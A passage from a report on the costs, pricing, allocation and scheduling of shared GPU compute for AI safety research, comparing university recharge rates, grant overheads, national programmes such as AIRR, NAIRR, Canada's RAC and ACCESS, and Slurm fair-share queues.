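If a federal grant paid for all $5 million of the example cluster's hardware, the $1 million of annual depreciation would drop out of the calculation. The rate at 70% billed use would fall from $3.26 to $1.63, and Project B's bill would fall to about $35,100. But users would be paying only for electricity, staff and upkeep, so their fees would not cover replacing the machine when the GPUs wear out.

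If a chip maker donated the same GPUs, however, the university could depreciate them at their fair market value, unless it had already counted the gift as its own contribution to a federal grant. The eCFR also bars depreciation on assets past their depreciable life. So if the university had bought the example cluster's GPUs itself or received them from a company, and they still worked in the sixth year, the rate would fall that year.

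Two universities can therefore run identical machines, recover every cost they are allowed to recover, and charge very different prices.

### Why a grant may favour buying a server

Universities also charge grants for indirect costs, meaning buildings and administration, as a percentage of direct costs. They negotiate the percentage with the government and apply it to only part of the budget. Under the eCFR definition, that part includes salaries, supplies, travel and services, but not equipment.

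A GPU server counts as equipment, so it is exempt from indirect costs, but cloud bills and pool charges often count as services and are not exempt. The definition also excludes "rental costs", so universities have some room to argue that renting a cloud GPU should be exempt. The table shows a hypothetical grant that spends $70,000 on computing, almost exactly what Project B needs, at a university with a 55% indirect-cost rate.

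| | Buy a server | Pay for pool time |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Travel | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Computing | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Amount subject to indirect costs | $105,000 | $175,000 |
| Indirect costs at 55% | $57,750 | $96,250 |
| **Total grant needed** | **$232,750** | **$271,250** |

Choosing the pool adds $38,500 to the grant without buying any more computing. If the funder will not go above $232,750, the researcher can afford only about $45,200 of pool time. At $3.26 per GPU-hour, that buys 13,900 GPU-hours instead of 21,500.

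The server would be a poor substitute for Project B. If $70,000 bought two GPUs, they would take 448 days to do the work that 64 GPUs do in two weeks. But a lab with steadier needs has a good reason to buy its own machine, even if it sits idle most of the time. The lab also uses the university's power, cooling and floor space, though the purchase contributes nothing to indirect costs. The funding agency generally has to approve an expensive server in writing, which slows such purchases.

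Lower indirect-cost rates would shrink the distortion. At 15%, the gap between the two budgets would be $10,500. In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced a flat 15% rate for all its grants, but a federal court blocked it. OMB's 2026 proposal leaves the system for negotiating rates unchanged, citing Congress's call for further analysis first, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*.

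The changes that did take effect are narrower. NIH (2026) went back to older indirect-cost provisions because that year's spending law required it. In 2024, NIH had raised both how much of each payment to a partner organisation attracts indirect costs and the flat rate for organisations that have not negotiated their own. Both increases were reversed. The second reversal could matter to a small nonprofit like Project B's if NIH funded it. Neither reversal changes the advantage of buying equipment over paying for services.

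### Condo nodes

Some universities offer a compromise called a condo. A research group buys a node, and the university installs and runs it as part of the shared cluster. The group usually gets first use of its node, and other people can run jobs on it when the group doesn't need it. The purchase can still count as equipment, so the group keeps the exemption from indirect costs. The GPUs are also less likely to sit idle than in a private server.

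UC Merced's *CIRT recharge services* lists an annual charge of $495 for condo nodes. An eight-GPU server drawing an average of 6 kilowatts would use about $7,900 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so if the fee applies to such a machine, the university pays most of its running costs.

A rough calculation shows when a condo node is worth buying. At the example cluster's price of $50,000 per GPU, an eight-GPU node costs $400,000, or about $80,500 a year over five years with UC Merced's fee. At $3.26 per GPU-hour, the same computing time in the pool would cost more than the node only if the group used the node for at least 35% of the year. But 55% indirect costs raise the pool's cost to the grant to $5.06 per GPU-hour, which lowers that threshold to 23%. If the group would use the node between 23% and 35% of the year, buying it saves the grant money only because of how the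 university calculates overheads.

Project A falls well short of both. The student would use eight GPUs for 400 of the roughly 4,400 hours in six months, or 9% of the time. Six months of depreciation on the node would be $40,000, nearly four times the cost of using the pool. A condo makes more sense for a lab with several such students, who could take turns using it.

### What universities charge in practice

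Published rates vary far more than the example suggests. At the top end, Duke University School of Medicine charges $3.50 per GPU-hour, which researchers can pay from grants, departmental money or start-up funds for new faculty. The price excludes indirect costs, so the total charge to a grant with a 55% indirect cost rate would be about $5.40 per GPU-hour.

South Dakota State University's *HPC Cluster Resource Allocation and Cost Recovery Model* lists a price equivalent to $0.84 per hour for an A100, an older chip than the H100. This is less than half the commercial median of $1.94. The university offers its largest users a separate bulk rate, which should help keep them but does little for a student with a small project.

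Outside users often pay more. In Virginia Tech's *Approved Service Center Rates* (2026), a GPU-hour costs $1.13 for internal users and $1.82 for external ones. The university also charges external users about 61% more for storage, backup and consulting, so the increase looks more like a standard markup than a response to demand for GPUs. UC Merced charges outsiders double for ordinary processor time but only about 10% more for technical support. Universities can charge outsiders more because the equal-treatment requirement covers only their own activities.

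Project B's team, an independent safety nonprofit, would pay about $39,200 at Virginia Tech's external rate, while an internal group would pay $24,300 for the same work. The team might save money by working with a professor there, if the professor took a real part in the research.

Oakland University, in Michigan, gives researchers a base amount of computing and sells them more if they run out. Its *Matilda HPC Cluster Rates 2025-FY26* prices extra GPU-hours at 17.1 cents each. Researchers can use the base amount on GPUs or ordinary processors and switch between them without asking permission, with one GPU-hour counting as about ten processor-hours. The base amount lets a student test an idea before finding any money.

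Some universities deliberately charge less than cost. Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge* describes a "subsidized recharge model" for Stanford's Marlowe cluster. From January to August 2026, medium and large projects paid 25 cents per GPU-hour. Users with basic access paid 20 cents, but the cluster could stop their jobs to make room for others.

Governments can subsidise prices in the same way. In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, India's national AI programme, offered to pay up to 40% of the cost when eligible users rented GPUs from approved private companies. A 40% subsidy would cut the example pool's rate to $1.96 and Project A's bill to about $6,300. This spreads public money over more projects than free access would, but the student still has to pay the rest.

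| | Internal price per GPU-hour | Cost of Project A |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland University, beyond the free base | $0.171 | $550 |
| Stanford Data Science, medium and large projects | $0.25 | $800 |
| South Dakota State University, A100 | $0.84 | $2,700 |
| Virginia Tech | $1.13 | $3,600 |
| Example pool | $3.26 | $10,400 |
| Duke University School of Medicine | $3.50 | $11,200 |

The highest price is about 20 times the lowest, even though Oakland describes its rate as cost recovery. Some of the difference must come from the chips, since an hour on an old GPU provides much less computing. The rest could come from who bought the hardware, whether it has finished depreciating, and how much of the staff and electricity the university pays for centrally. The published prices don't separate these factors, so a low rate is weak evidence that a university runs its machines efficiently.

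### For and against charging

Charging gives researchers a reason not to waste GPU time. At $3.26 per GPU-hour, each of Project A's two-hour sessions on eight GPUs costs about $52. If the student accidentally left one running for another 14 hours overnight, that would add $365. The student would also have much more reason to check whether every session needs eight GPUs than if compute were free and plentiful, because running all 200 sessions on one GPU would cost $1,300 instead of $10,400.

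It is hard to say how much waste charging prevents. The best evidence would come from a university that started charging for a previously free cluster and recorded who used it, and for what, before and after. Stanford raised its price for basic access from 15 cents to 20 cents in January 2026, but such a small increase would reveal little about what happens when a pool starts charging several dollars.

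Charging for access also helps the pool's operators learn what users need. If labs keep paying $3.26 when they could rent elsewhere, they presumably value the machine at least that much, and if the pool sells out at that price, its operators have a good case for expanding it. However, a lab's spending also depends on its budget, so a well-funded group may pay for a routine experiment while a student with a better idea can't afford to try it.

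Nine national universities and two research institutes in Japan jointly run mdx, a non-profit research cloud with 320 A100 GPUs. Suzumura, Sugiki and colleagues (2022), who helped build it, argue in *mdx* that even a non-profit platform has to collect maintenance costs from its users if it is to last. But they also report that when supercomputer centres served users in order of arrival, a few better-funded groups typically took up most of the machine. They concluded that mdx needed different kinds of scheduling and pricing to give others a fair chance. They report this pattern from experience and did not measure it, but it fits what one would expect when only some researchers can pay.

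For safety research, charging works best for an organisation that already has money and needs compute quickly. If Project B's nonprofit has $70,100 and the pool has 64 free GPUs, it can start within its two weeks' notice. If it has to raise the money first, it will almost certainly miss the model's release. Grant-holders have a similar problem, because they often fix their budgets long before anyone knows which models will need testing.

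Charging users hurts exploratory work most. Funders usually want to see some early results before they pay for a project, and a student without a grant may need GPU time to produce them. It would be hard to justify paying for Project A's many dead ends. A supervisor who has to approve $52 for every session may steer the student towards a question more likely to produce results. A free base amount of compute, like Oakland's, prevents much of this harm if it is large enough.

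Charging the full average cost also turns away work that the pool could do cheaply. When a GPU would otherwise sit idle, running a job on it costs little more than the electricity, perhaps 15 cents an hour. A student whose experiment is worth $1 per GPU-hour will not pay $3.26, so the GPU stays idle. At 70% billed use, the example cluster has 262,800 unsold GPU-hours a year. Maintenance and gaps too short to use take up some of them, but the total is 82 times what Project A needs. The pool could give many of those hours away at little extra cost, but it would then need another way to decide who gets them.

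## Free compute awarded by application

Most national pools charge academic users nothing but require them to apply, so a student with no grant can get access. However, decisions take time, each programme limits who may apply and how much they may request, and some of the largest awards go only to particular fields.

Britain's AIRR, America's NAIRR and Canada's Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) all work like this, though they deal with scarcity very differently.

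### AIRR's routes

AIRR divides applicants by size. Of the five routes below, only the two smallest are still open.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Who reviews | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in any sector | Up to 10,000 | Delivery team | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | Delivery team | Open |
| Innovator | UK researchers in any sector | 50,000 to 150,000 | Other applicants | Closed January 2026 |
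| AI for Science | Researchers in named fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | Independent panel | Closed December 2025 |
| AI open access | Researchers in named fields | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | Other applicants | Closed July 2026 |

For Gateway, a member of the delivery team reads each application and considers what is new about its use of AI, what it will produce, and how it supports government priorities. The application then goes into one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI shares out the available compute, starting with the top tier. If there isn't enough for everyone in that tier, applicants who have never used AIRR get priority, and UKRI can allocate the rest by lottery. The middle tier may get what is left, again by lottery. Anyone who misses out has to apply again.

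Winners have three months to use their hours. They can ask for a start date up to a month after applying, but they can't defer it once UKRI makes the award, and extensions are rare. A project that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

Rapid Access is a quicker route for firms developing AI products that are not yet on the market. UKRI aims to review applications weekly and give successful firms access within two weeks. The reviewer checks only that the project is in scope, would benefit from AIRR and raises no compliance concerns.

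The larger routes have stricter requirements. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes the Innovator route, which had 2 million GPU-hours to award, enough for 13 projects of the maximum size. UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they hadn't, the first month was a trial, and UKRI held back most of the hours until the team had shown that its work could scale. University projects needed a leader at lecturer level or above, so a postdoctoral researcher could lead a Gateway project but not an Innovator project.

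*AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered up to a million GPU-hours for materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven scientific discovery. The *AI open access call* kept those fields, raised the maximum to 1.4 million and lowered the minimum to 50,000. Its total budget was 8 million GPU-hours, about two months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Projects could last six or twelve months, and the earliest could start 38 days after applications closed. That is fast for awards of this size, but a team that was ready in August was too late to apply.

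All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The calls do not list publishing results as a requirement, although each award has its own terms.

### How the three projects fare at AIRR

Project A, the interpretability study, needs 3,200 GPU-hours, less than a third of the Gateway limit. But the student wants to spread 200 sessions over six months, and a Gateway award lasts only three. Fitting everything into one award would mean about 15 sessions a week instead of eight, leaving much less time to think between experiments.

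The student could instead apply for a second award. UKRI allows repeat applications as long as each project stands alone, but the student would no longer be a new user. Suppose a fortnight's budget covers ten awards and 15 applications reach the top tier, including the student's and nine from new users. If the new users all go first, the student and five others compete for the one remaining award. The student may also need a supervisor to lead the project, because a project leader's university contract must outlast the project, and many doctoral students have no such contract.

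Project B, the evaluation, needs 21,504 GPU-hours, which is more than twice the Gateway limit but less than half the minimum for Innovator or AI open access. It exceeds the Rapid Access limit by only 1,504 GPU-hours, but that route is for firms. Some British charities are also registered companies, so the nonprofit might be formally eligible, though it would struggle to present an independent safety test as product development.

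If the team did get in, it could request a top-up only after using 18,000 GPU-hours, which at 64 GPUs would take until late on the twelfth day. The remaining 2,000 GPU-hours would last 31 hours. Unless UKRI approved the request in that time, the evaluation would stop a day short of finishing.

Gateway could still be useful if the nonprofit applied before it knew the release date. It could request a start date up to a month ahead and would then have three months to use 10,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to run 64 GPUs for six and a half days, which would allow four attempts at each task instead of ten. The application would have to be convincing without naming the model, and the hours would expire if the developer delayed the release for too long. As a small non-academic organisation, the nonprofit would also have to cover at least 30% of the project's eligible costs, though staff time might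 be enough.

Project C, the pretraining experiment, is too big for Innovator, which would have covered only seven of its ten runs. Its 200,000 GPU-hours were exactly the minimum for AI for Science and fitted easily within AI open access. Its eligibility would have depended on its subject. Neither call listed safety as a field, but AI open access included "development of novel algorithms and software tools" in AI for scientific discovery. A team could argue that a new way of training safer models belongs there, but it would be harder to make that case for an experiment designed only to find out why models misbehave.

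AI open access also came with usage quotas, meant to keep access predictable and fair. If the quotas gave Project C equal monthly shares, each would be about 33,000 GPU-hours. One run needs 20,000, so some runs would have to stop partway through and resume the following month.

### NAIRR research awards

Applicants to NAIRR request what a research project needs rather than applying within a size band. They must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, and the project must involve AI. Universities and nonprofits qualify, and some companies may. Only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens.

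*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application procedure. The short proposal covers the scientific goal, the computing estimate, the support needed and the team. Reviewers consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is ready and feasible, whether the team has relevant experience, and whether the project needs NAIRR. A committee with members from every organisation that supplies resources then matches successful projects to machines, and may change the amount of compute or the machine.

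Applicants should hear back within three months. Getting set up on the machine takes another one to three weeks, and the work must be finished within a year.

Many proposals fail because of their computing estimate. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives an example of a request for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants mention earlier experiments that took 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours but don't explain how they got from those to 72,000. A better example lists 200 training runs by task and cites an earlier run that took about 500 GPU-hours.

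The arithmetic for Project A is simple, but the student would find it harder to explain why the study needs 200 sessions, because nobody knows in advance how many ideas will fail. A start-up award, which lasts up to three months on one machine, could help. Applying takes only an online form, with an optional page of description, and review takes up to two weeks. The student could use the award to measure how much computing a typical week takes, then apply for a full award, which would comfortably cover six months.

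Project B would almost certainly get its compute too late. Getting even a start-up award could take up the project's two weeks' notice before anyone had set up an account, and NAIRR caps these awards because they are meant for testing.

Project C would need 256 GPUs at once. Of the five NAIRR systems that Dahan and colleagues list with H100-class chips, only DeltaAI, with 456, and Vista, with 608, have that many. The project would use about 5% of DeltaAI's annual GPU-hours. *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested at a 2024 congressional hearing that part of NAIRR be set aside for a few "big-ticket projects" each year. That would suit Project C, but each such project would leave less compute for small ones.

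NAIRR could also let an evaluator test some closed models without paying the API fees, which a cluster alone can't do. Its suppliers include Anthropic and OpenAI, and Michael and Middelkoop's examples include a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits. However, there may be a conflict of interest, because every supplier has a seat on the matching committee. Applicants can ask to be hidden from companies only if they request government-funded resources alone, so a team that wants credits to test a company's model may have to show that company its plans first.

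In return for free access, researchers must share their results. Columbia University tells applicants they will have to submit short progress reports after one month and six months, and a three-page final report. They must also publish and release what the project produces "to the extent possible". That qualification matters to safety researchers because if an evaluator publishes every test question, developers may train later models on them, and a full record of how a model completed a dangerous task could help someone repeat it.

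### Canada's Resource Allocation Competition

Applicants to Canada's yearly competition ask for GPU time in RGU-years. An RGU, or reference GPU unit, measures how powerful a chip is, so an hour on a fast GPU uses more of an award than an hour on a slow one. The minimum request is 25 RGU-years, which is about two H100s running all year, or roughly 18,000 GPU-hours, if an H100 counts as about 12 RGUs.

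More than 100 volunteer academics on ten subject committees review new applications. They give each one a single score based on the science, the project's feasibility, how well the resources suit it and how efficiently the team is likely to use them. Technical staff separately check the choice of machine, the software and the size of the request. Some renewals and existing multi-year awards need only the technical check.

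The Digital Research Alliance of Canada then reduces the requests to fit the available compute. In 2025 it awarded 31% of the GPU time requested overall. The share varied by applicant, depending on the score, the technical case, the group's size and research area, and evidence that the group had used GPUs before. The Alliance's stated principle is that all applicants should share the burden of a shortage.

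Anyone with an account, including groups below the minimum and students sponsored by their supervisors, can still use the machines opportunistically. They get no guaranteed amount of compute, and their jobs have lower priority. The Alliance allocated about 70% of its GPU capacity in 2025, which left room for these users. Many groups use more than the competition's minimum this way. The Alliance advises them to keep jobs in the queue, ask for little at a time and accept longer waits.

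Project A needs only about 4 RGU-years, which is below the minimum, so it would have to run opportunistically. Its two-hour jobs are short enough to fit into gaps, but the student needs eight GPUs at once and wants them during working hours, and an opportunistic job might start at 3 a.m. Project B, at about 30 RGU-years, just passes the minimum, but a yearly competition is no help with two weeks' notice. An independent nonprofit would also probably need a partner at a Canadian university.

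Project C could apply for the 274 RGU-years it needs. If it received 31% of its request, the average share, it would have 62,000 GPU-hours, enough for three runs. The team could train each version of its model once, but could not tell whether differences between the versions were real or due to chance.

For an experiment like this, a lottery may be better than a cut. If ten teams each receive 31% of the compute they need, possibly none of them can finish the experiment it planned, but if three teams receive all they need, those three can finish. Cuts do less damage to work that divides easily, such as an evaluation that can still be informative with fewer tasks or repetitions. AIRR's tiers and lotteries favour giving projects all the compute they need, while Canada's method gives some compute to more groups.

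### Why cuts reward inflated requests

Suppose a pool has 10,000 GPU-hours and cuts every request by the same percentage until they fit:

award = capacity × own request ÷ total requests

Two labs each need 10,000 GPU-hours.

| | X requests | Y requests | X receives | Y receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Only X inflates | 30,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
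| Both inflate | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Lab X gets more by asking for more, whatever Lab Y does, and the same is true for Lab Y. If both triple their requests, each gets the same allocation as before, but the pool's records show demand for 60,000 GPU-hours when the labs need only 20,000. Anyone who uses those records to decide how much capacity to build will overestimate the need.

Newcomers lose the most. If a third lab joins and asks for only the 10,000 GPU-hours it needs, it receives about 1,400. It would have received 3,300 if every lab had asked for only what it needed. Established labs know from earlier rounds how deep the cuts are, but a student applying for the first time may not.

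The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and leave some of it unused. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating their needs, which is surely part of the explanation, since even honest researchers leave a margin for failed experiments. But a group that expects to receive a third of its request also has little reason to trim it.

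Canada's scores and technical checks reduce the incentive to exaggerate requests but don't remove it. A reviewer can spot a request that is ten times too large, but will struggle to prove that an exploratory project needs 150 sessions rather than 200. Asking for evidence of past use helps more, because past use is harder to exaggerate. This requirement also favours groups that already have access, although in Canada a new group can build a record through opportunistic use.

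Another solution is to check afterwards how much of its award each project used. DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, cancels unused hours every quarter. It reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their award and large ones that use less than 80%, according to *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how British research computing is shared out (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). This makes an inflated request riskier, but it can push people to run pointless jobs at the end of a quarter. It would also suit Project B badly, because the hours could expire before the model came out.

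### ACCESS and its exchangeable credits

An AIRR applicant chooses a machine on the application form, while NAIRR's committee assigns one. ACCESS first awards credits, in one of four size tiers, and the researcher later exchanges them for time on a machine of their choice. The exchange rates are based on benchmark tests of how much work each machine can do.

Researchers can therefore spend their remaining credits on another machine without another review, for example if the first has a long queue or is about to close. The credits would suit Project B especially well because the nonprofit could apply before it knew which model it would test. It could then pick a machine when the developer announced the release, though it would still have to find 64 free GPUs.

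The exchange rates can't be right for every project. Suppose an H100-hour costs two credits and an A100-hour costs one, because the H100 is twice as fast on the benchmark. If Project A's code runs only 1.5 times as fast on the H100, the student gets a third more work from the same credits by using the A100. A pretraining team whose code runs three times as fast on the H100 should choose the H100. If many users work this out, they will send their jobs to the machines that suit them, which is a good result, but queues will form for any machine priced too low.

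Zachariadis and colleagues recommend developing exchange rates for Britain's public machines. They cite the Large Hadron Collider's computing grid, which tests its computers on real physics workloads and gets results that repeat to within 1%. AI research is more varied, so a single benchmark would probably describe it less well.

### Whether safety is a priority

Safety was an early priority of the NAIRR pilot. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the NSF told Congress in February 2024 that the pilot would initially prioritise "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", along with applications in health, the environment and infrastructure, as McKenzie reported. An early list of focus areas, which Columbia University reproduces, included research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy".

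By September 2025 the list, as Michael and Middelkoop present it, no longer contained the word "safety". Its first item covers AI methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The practical effect may be small, because Project A's subject is now listed by name and the programme's example projects include benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security and trust, which describes Project B well. Project C is less certain. A study of why models deceive their developers could count as research on trust, but a reviewer would have to agree. NAIRR considers projects outside its focus areas only as a second priority.

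None of AIRR's large calls made safety a priority area. The first, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), invited proposals in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Researchers had one week to apply. A safety team could have applied under fundamental AI research. The later calls focused on AI as a tool for science, which left less room for safety projects. They scored applicants on ethics and responsible research, but that criterion covers how a team carries out its project and gives no extra credit for studying safety.

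Gateway is more open to safety research. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and can explain their decisions, and methods for detecting bias, so an interpretability student should easily be able to show that their work is in scope. But UKRI is especially keen on projects that serve the government's missions and industrial strategy, such as economic growth and clean energy, so the student may end up writing about safer streets or the health service in the application to improve its chances.

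Canada scores each project on its merits within its discipline. Most technical safety work would presumably go to the computer science and mathematics committee. This process neither favours nor excludes safety research, and a proposal's success depends largely on whether the committee's members find its question important.

The work that the programmes support matters more than their stated priorities, but there is little data on it. Salmon's report on the AIRR evaluation gives a total of 414 projects at 43 universities but no figure for safety research. The Alliance's account of its 702 applications has no such figure either. Safety research does receive some public compute, since Geodesic's four full training runs used about 0.2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. One project is almost no evidence of the total, and government bodies may have their own compute outside these competitions.

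NAIRR's awards would be the easiest to count, because NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract and resources. The count would depend heavily on how safety research is defined. A narrow definition would include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and research on models that deceive or resist their developers. A broad one would add privacy, security and the reliability of medical AI, and could easily make the count several times larger. Two people should sort the abstracts independently and compare their results, since short abstracts are often vague. They should also add up the computing awarded as well as the number of projects, because an award the size of Project C provides more than 60 times as much computing as one the size of Project A.

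Judging whether reviewers treat safety proposals fairly would require success rates by subject, which depend on data about rejected applications as well as awards. If 3% of awards went to safety, this could mean that reviewers disliked the subject or that few safety researchers applied.

### What review costs

Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed people at seven British organisations that run or fund research computing. Operators told them that an allocation review takes around 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications per round. One set of reviewers judges the science and another judges the computing, so a project can fail on either. DiRAC's full cycle, from opening a call to sending out letters, takes months.

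Staff time seems to be a minor expense for big awards, judging by these rough estimates from a few interviews. If a call the size of Innovator took 100 hours of review at £50 an hour, the review would cost £5,000, while the compute would be worth about £1.9 million at the 94 pence per GPU-hour implied by Isambard-AI's purchase price. For a small award, such as a Gateway award worth £9,400, a committee could easily spend a noticeable fraction of the award's value on deciding who should get it.

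The delay usually costs more than the review. Three months of a £40,000 salary is £10,000, which is more than the whole Gateway award, though most researchers do other work while they wait. An evaluator with a deadline may get the compute too late to use it.

Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that manual peer review, rather than hardware, limits how far these services can grow. This is plausible for a pool with spare capacity, and AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period its first evaluation covered. It does not fit Canada, where a faster committee would still have had far too few GPUs to meet the requests, even allowing for inflated requests.

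There are good reasons to keep some review. Public machines are expensive, so someone has to check that a team asking for 72,000 GPU-hours has explained why it needs them. Technical reviewers also help applicants by spotting missing software, inefficient code or a badly chosen machine before the project wastes its award. Without review, a free pool would have to allocate time by lottery, by order of arrival or by who could submit the most jobs. Unlike allocation by price, review also allows a careful reviewer to recognise a good idea from an unknown student.

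Reviewers are less reliable when an idea is unusual or the applicant has no track record. In several of the procedures above, applicants are asked for experience with similar work, which newcomers to the field don't have. AIRR gives new Gateway users priority partly to offset this, but previous GPU use is one of the criteria in its larger calls.

### Faster ways to decide

In distributed peer review, applicants review each other's proposals, so UKRI doesn't need to recruit outside reviewers or find a date when a panel can meet. On AIRR's larger calls, each applicant must assess up to five other proposals within three or four weeks, rating each from one to five stars and adding written comments. Anyone who misses the deadline or submits unfair scores forfeits their own application, according to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*.

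Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. UKRI deals with this by splitting applicants into separate pools, each with its own share of the compute. Reviewers in one pool assess proposals from another, so giving a harsh score doesn't improve their own chances.

An earlier UKRI pilot of the method cut the time between deadline and decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. UKRI (2025) also expects more consistent reviews, because more people read each proposal. The method doesn't necessarily save work. If 100 applicants each write five reviews at an hour per review, they spend 500 hours, several times what Zachariadis and colleagues' operators reported. The work moves from the funder to the applicants, who may not mind if they get a decision sooner.

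Safety projects may do worse under distributed review when they enter a call meant for other fields. Project C's reviewers could be working on fusion, new materials and medical imaging, and might have read nothing about misaligned language models. They would still have to decide whether a study of such models fits a call about scientific discovery, and how ambitious the study is. Organisers could choose a safety researcher for a panel, but distributed review includes one only if another safety team has applied.

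A pool can also match the amount of review to the size of the award. ACCESS, NAIRR's start-up awards and AIRR's smaller routes all do this to some extent, and Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a rapid route for Britain's wider network of public machines. They also suggest comparing what each project requested with what it used. A pool that did this could approve modest requests almost automatically, because even a completely wasted Gateway award would use little of its compute. It could then look closely at the next application from anyone who had wasted an award.

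Lotteries are faster still. If too many firms applied for AIRR's cloud credits, the government planned to screen applications for national benefit and deliverability, then hold a ballot for the 20 places. Eligible firms that lost would go on a reserve list, according to the *Cloud access call*. A ballot saves reviewers from inventing reasons to choose between proposals of similar quality, but an evaluator with a deadline can't plan around a one-in-three chance of getting compute.

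None of these methods fully solves Project B's problem, because each still starts with an application for a particular project. The nonprofit needs to get hours approved before the model exists and hold them until its release. ACCESS credits come closest to allowing this, but even with an award, the team would still have to wait its turn for 64 GPUs.

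## Queues and fair-share scheduling

A team that has won an award, or can pay, still has to wait for GPUs to become available. On a busy pool, the scheduler's settings determine how long the team waits, and for short experiments those settings can matter more than the size of the award.

### How Slurm picks the next job

Slurm gives every waiting job a score and normally tries to start the highest-scoring job first. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a manual page from the company that develops Slurm, gives the full formula. Without its minor terms, it is

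priority = (w₁ × age) + (w₂ × fair share) + (w₃ × job size) + (w₄ × service class)

Each factor in a job's priority runs from 0 to 1, and the pool's operators choose the weights. Age rises with the time a job has spent in the queue and by default reaches its maximum after seven days. Fair share is higher for groups that have used little of their share recently. Job size normally favours large requests, though operators can reverse this. Service class lets operators give higher priority to jobs from people who paid more or won the right to go first.

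Empire AI, a consortium of ten institutions in New York State, shares a cluster of 192 GPUs. *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* (Arias) lists the cluster's job-priority weights as 50,000 for fair share, 10,000 for age and 5,000 for job size. A job can therefore gain at most 10,000 points by waiting, while its group's recent use can change its priority by up to 50,000.

### How past use fades

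Slurm's original fair-share formula, which SchedMD's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor* sets out, is

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the fraction of the pool promised to the group, and U is the group's fraction of all recent use. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5. Older use counts for less. With a half-life of one week, 1,000 GPU-hours count as 500 after a week and 250 after two.

Suppose groups X and Y are each entitled to half of a pool where recorded usage has a one-week half-life. Group X has 8,000 GPU-hours on record and has just stopped running jobs after finishing a training run. Group Y has 2,000 on record and keeps using 1,000 a week, which replaces the amount that Slurm's decay removes. The last column uses Empire AI's fair-share weight.

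| Weeks since X stopped | X's recorded use | Y's recorded use | X's fair share | Y's fair share | Y's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 21,400 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 11,700 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.40 | −11,700 |

For the first week, a new job from Y goes ahead of a similar job from X, even if X's job has the maximum 10,000 points for waiting. After two weeks the groups are level, and then X moves ahead.

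Newer versions of Slurm use a different method by default. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes this method, which divides each group's share by its use and then ranks the users. If X and Y had one user each, the higher-ranked user would score 1.0 and the other 0.5. Y would therefore lead by 25,000 points until the second week, when the order would reverse.

The ranking also puts every member of a group that has used less compute ahead of every member of a group that has used more. If Project A's student belongs to a lab that has just run something like Project C, the student starts behind everyone in labs that have used less, even if the student hasn't used any GPU-hours.

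Pools differ a lot in how quickly they penalise use. At Arizona State University, a user's fair-share factor halves with every 10,000 "core-hour equivalents" on their record, and an hour on an H100 counts as 40 of these, according to ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. The factor therefore halves with every 250 GPU-hours, ignoring the smaller amounts counted for processors and memory. Recorded use has a half-life of one week, so Project A, which uses about 123 GPU-hours a week, would settle at a factor of around 0.6. Project B would use 1,536 GPU-hours on its first day, and its factor would fall below 0.02.

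Michigan State University's computing centre, ICER, found that its fair-share settings were too harsh because even moderate use reduced the factor to zero, leaving moderate users with no advantage over the heaviest ones. ICER's *Tuning FairShare Priority Calculation* (2026) describes the fix made in July. The factor now reaches zero after roughly 1,900 GPU-hours, or about two days on 40 GPUs. Project A would take more than three months to use that much, and Project B would take 30 hours.

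Groups that have used more than their share get a low score, but they can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle. Operators can also shorten the half-life of past use. A SchedMD employee calculated in the support ticket *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025) that a one-day half-life removes 96.9% of an idle user's past use in five days. This would help an evaluation team that works in bursts, but it would also let heavy users return to the front of the queue within a week.

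### Filling the gaps

The job at the top of the queue often needs more GPUs than are free. If the jobs behind it had to wait too, the free GPUs would sit idle. Slurm therefore uses backfill, which starts a lower-priority job early if this won't delay the expected start of any higher-priority job, according to SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*.

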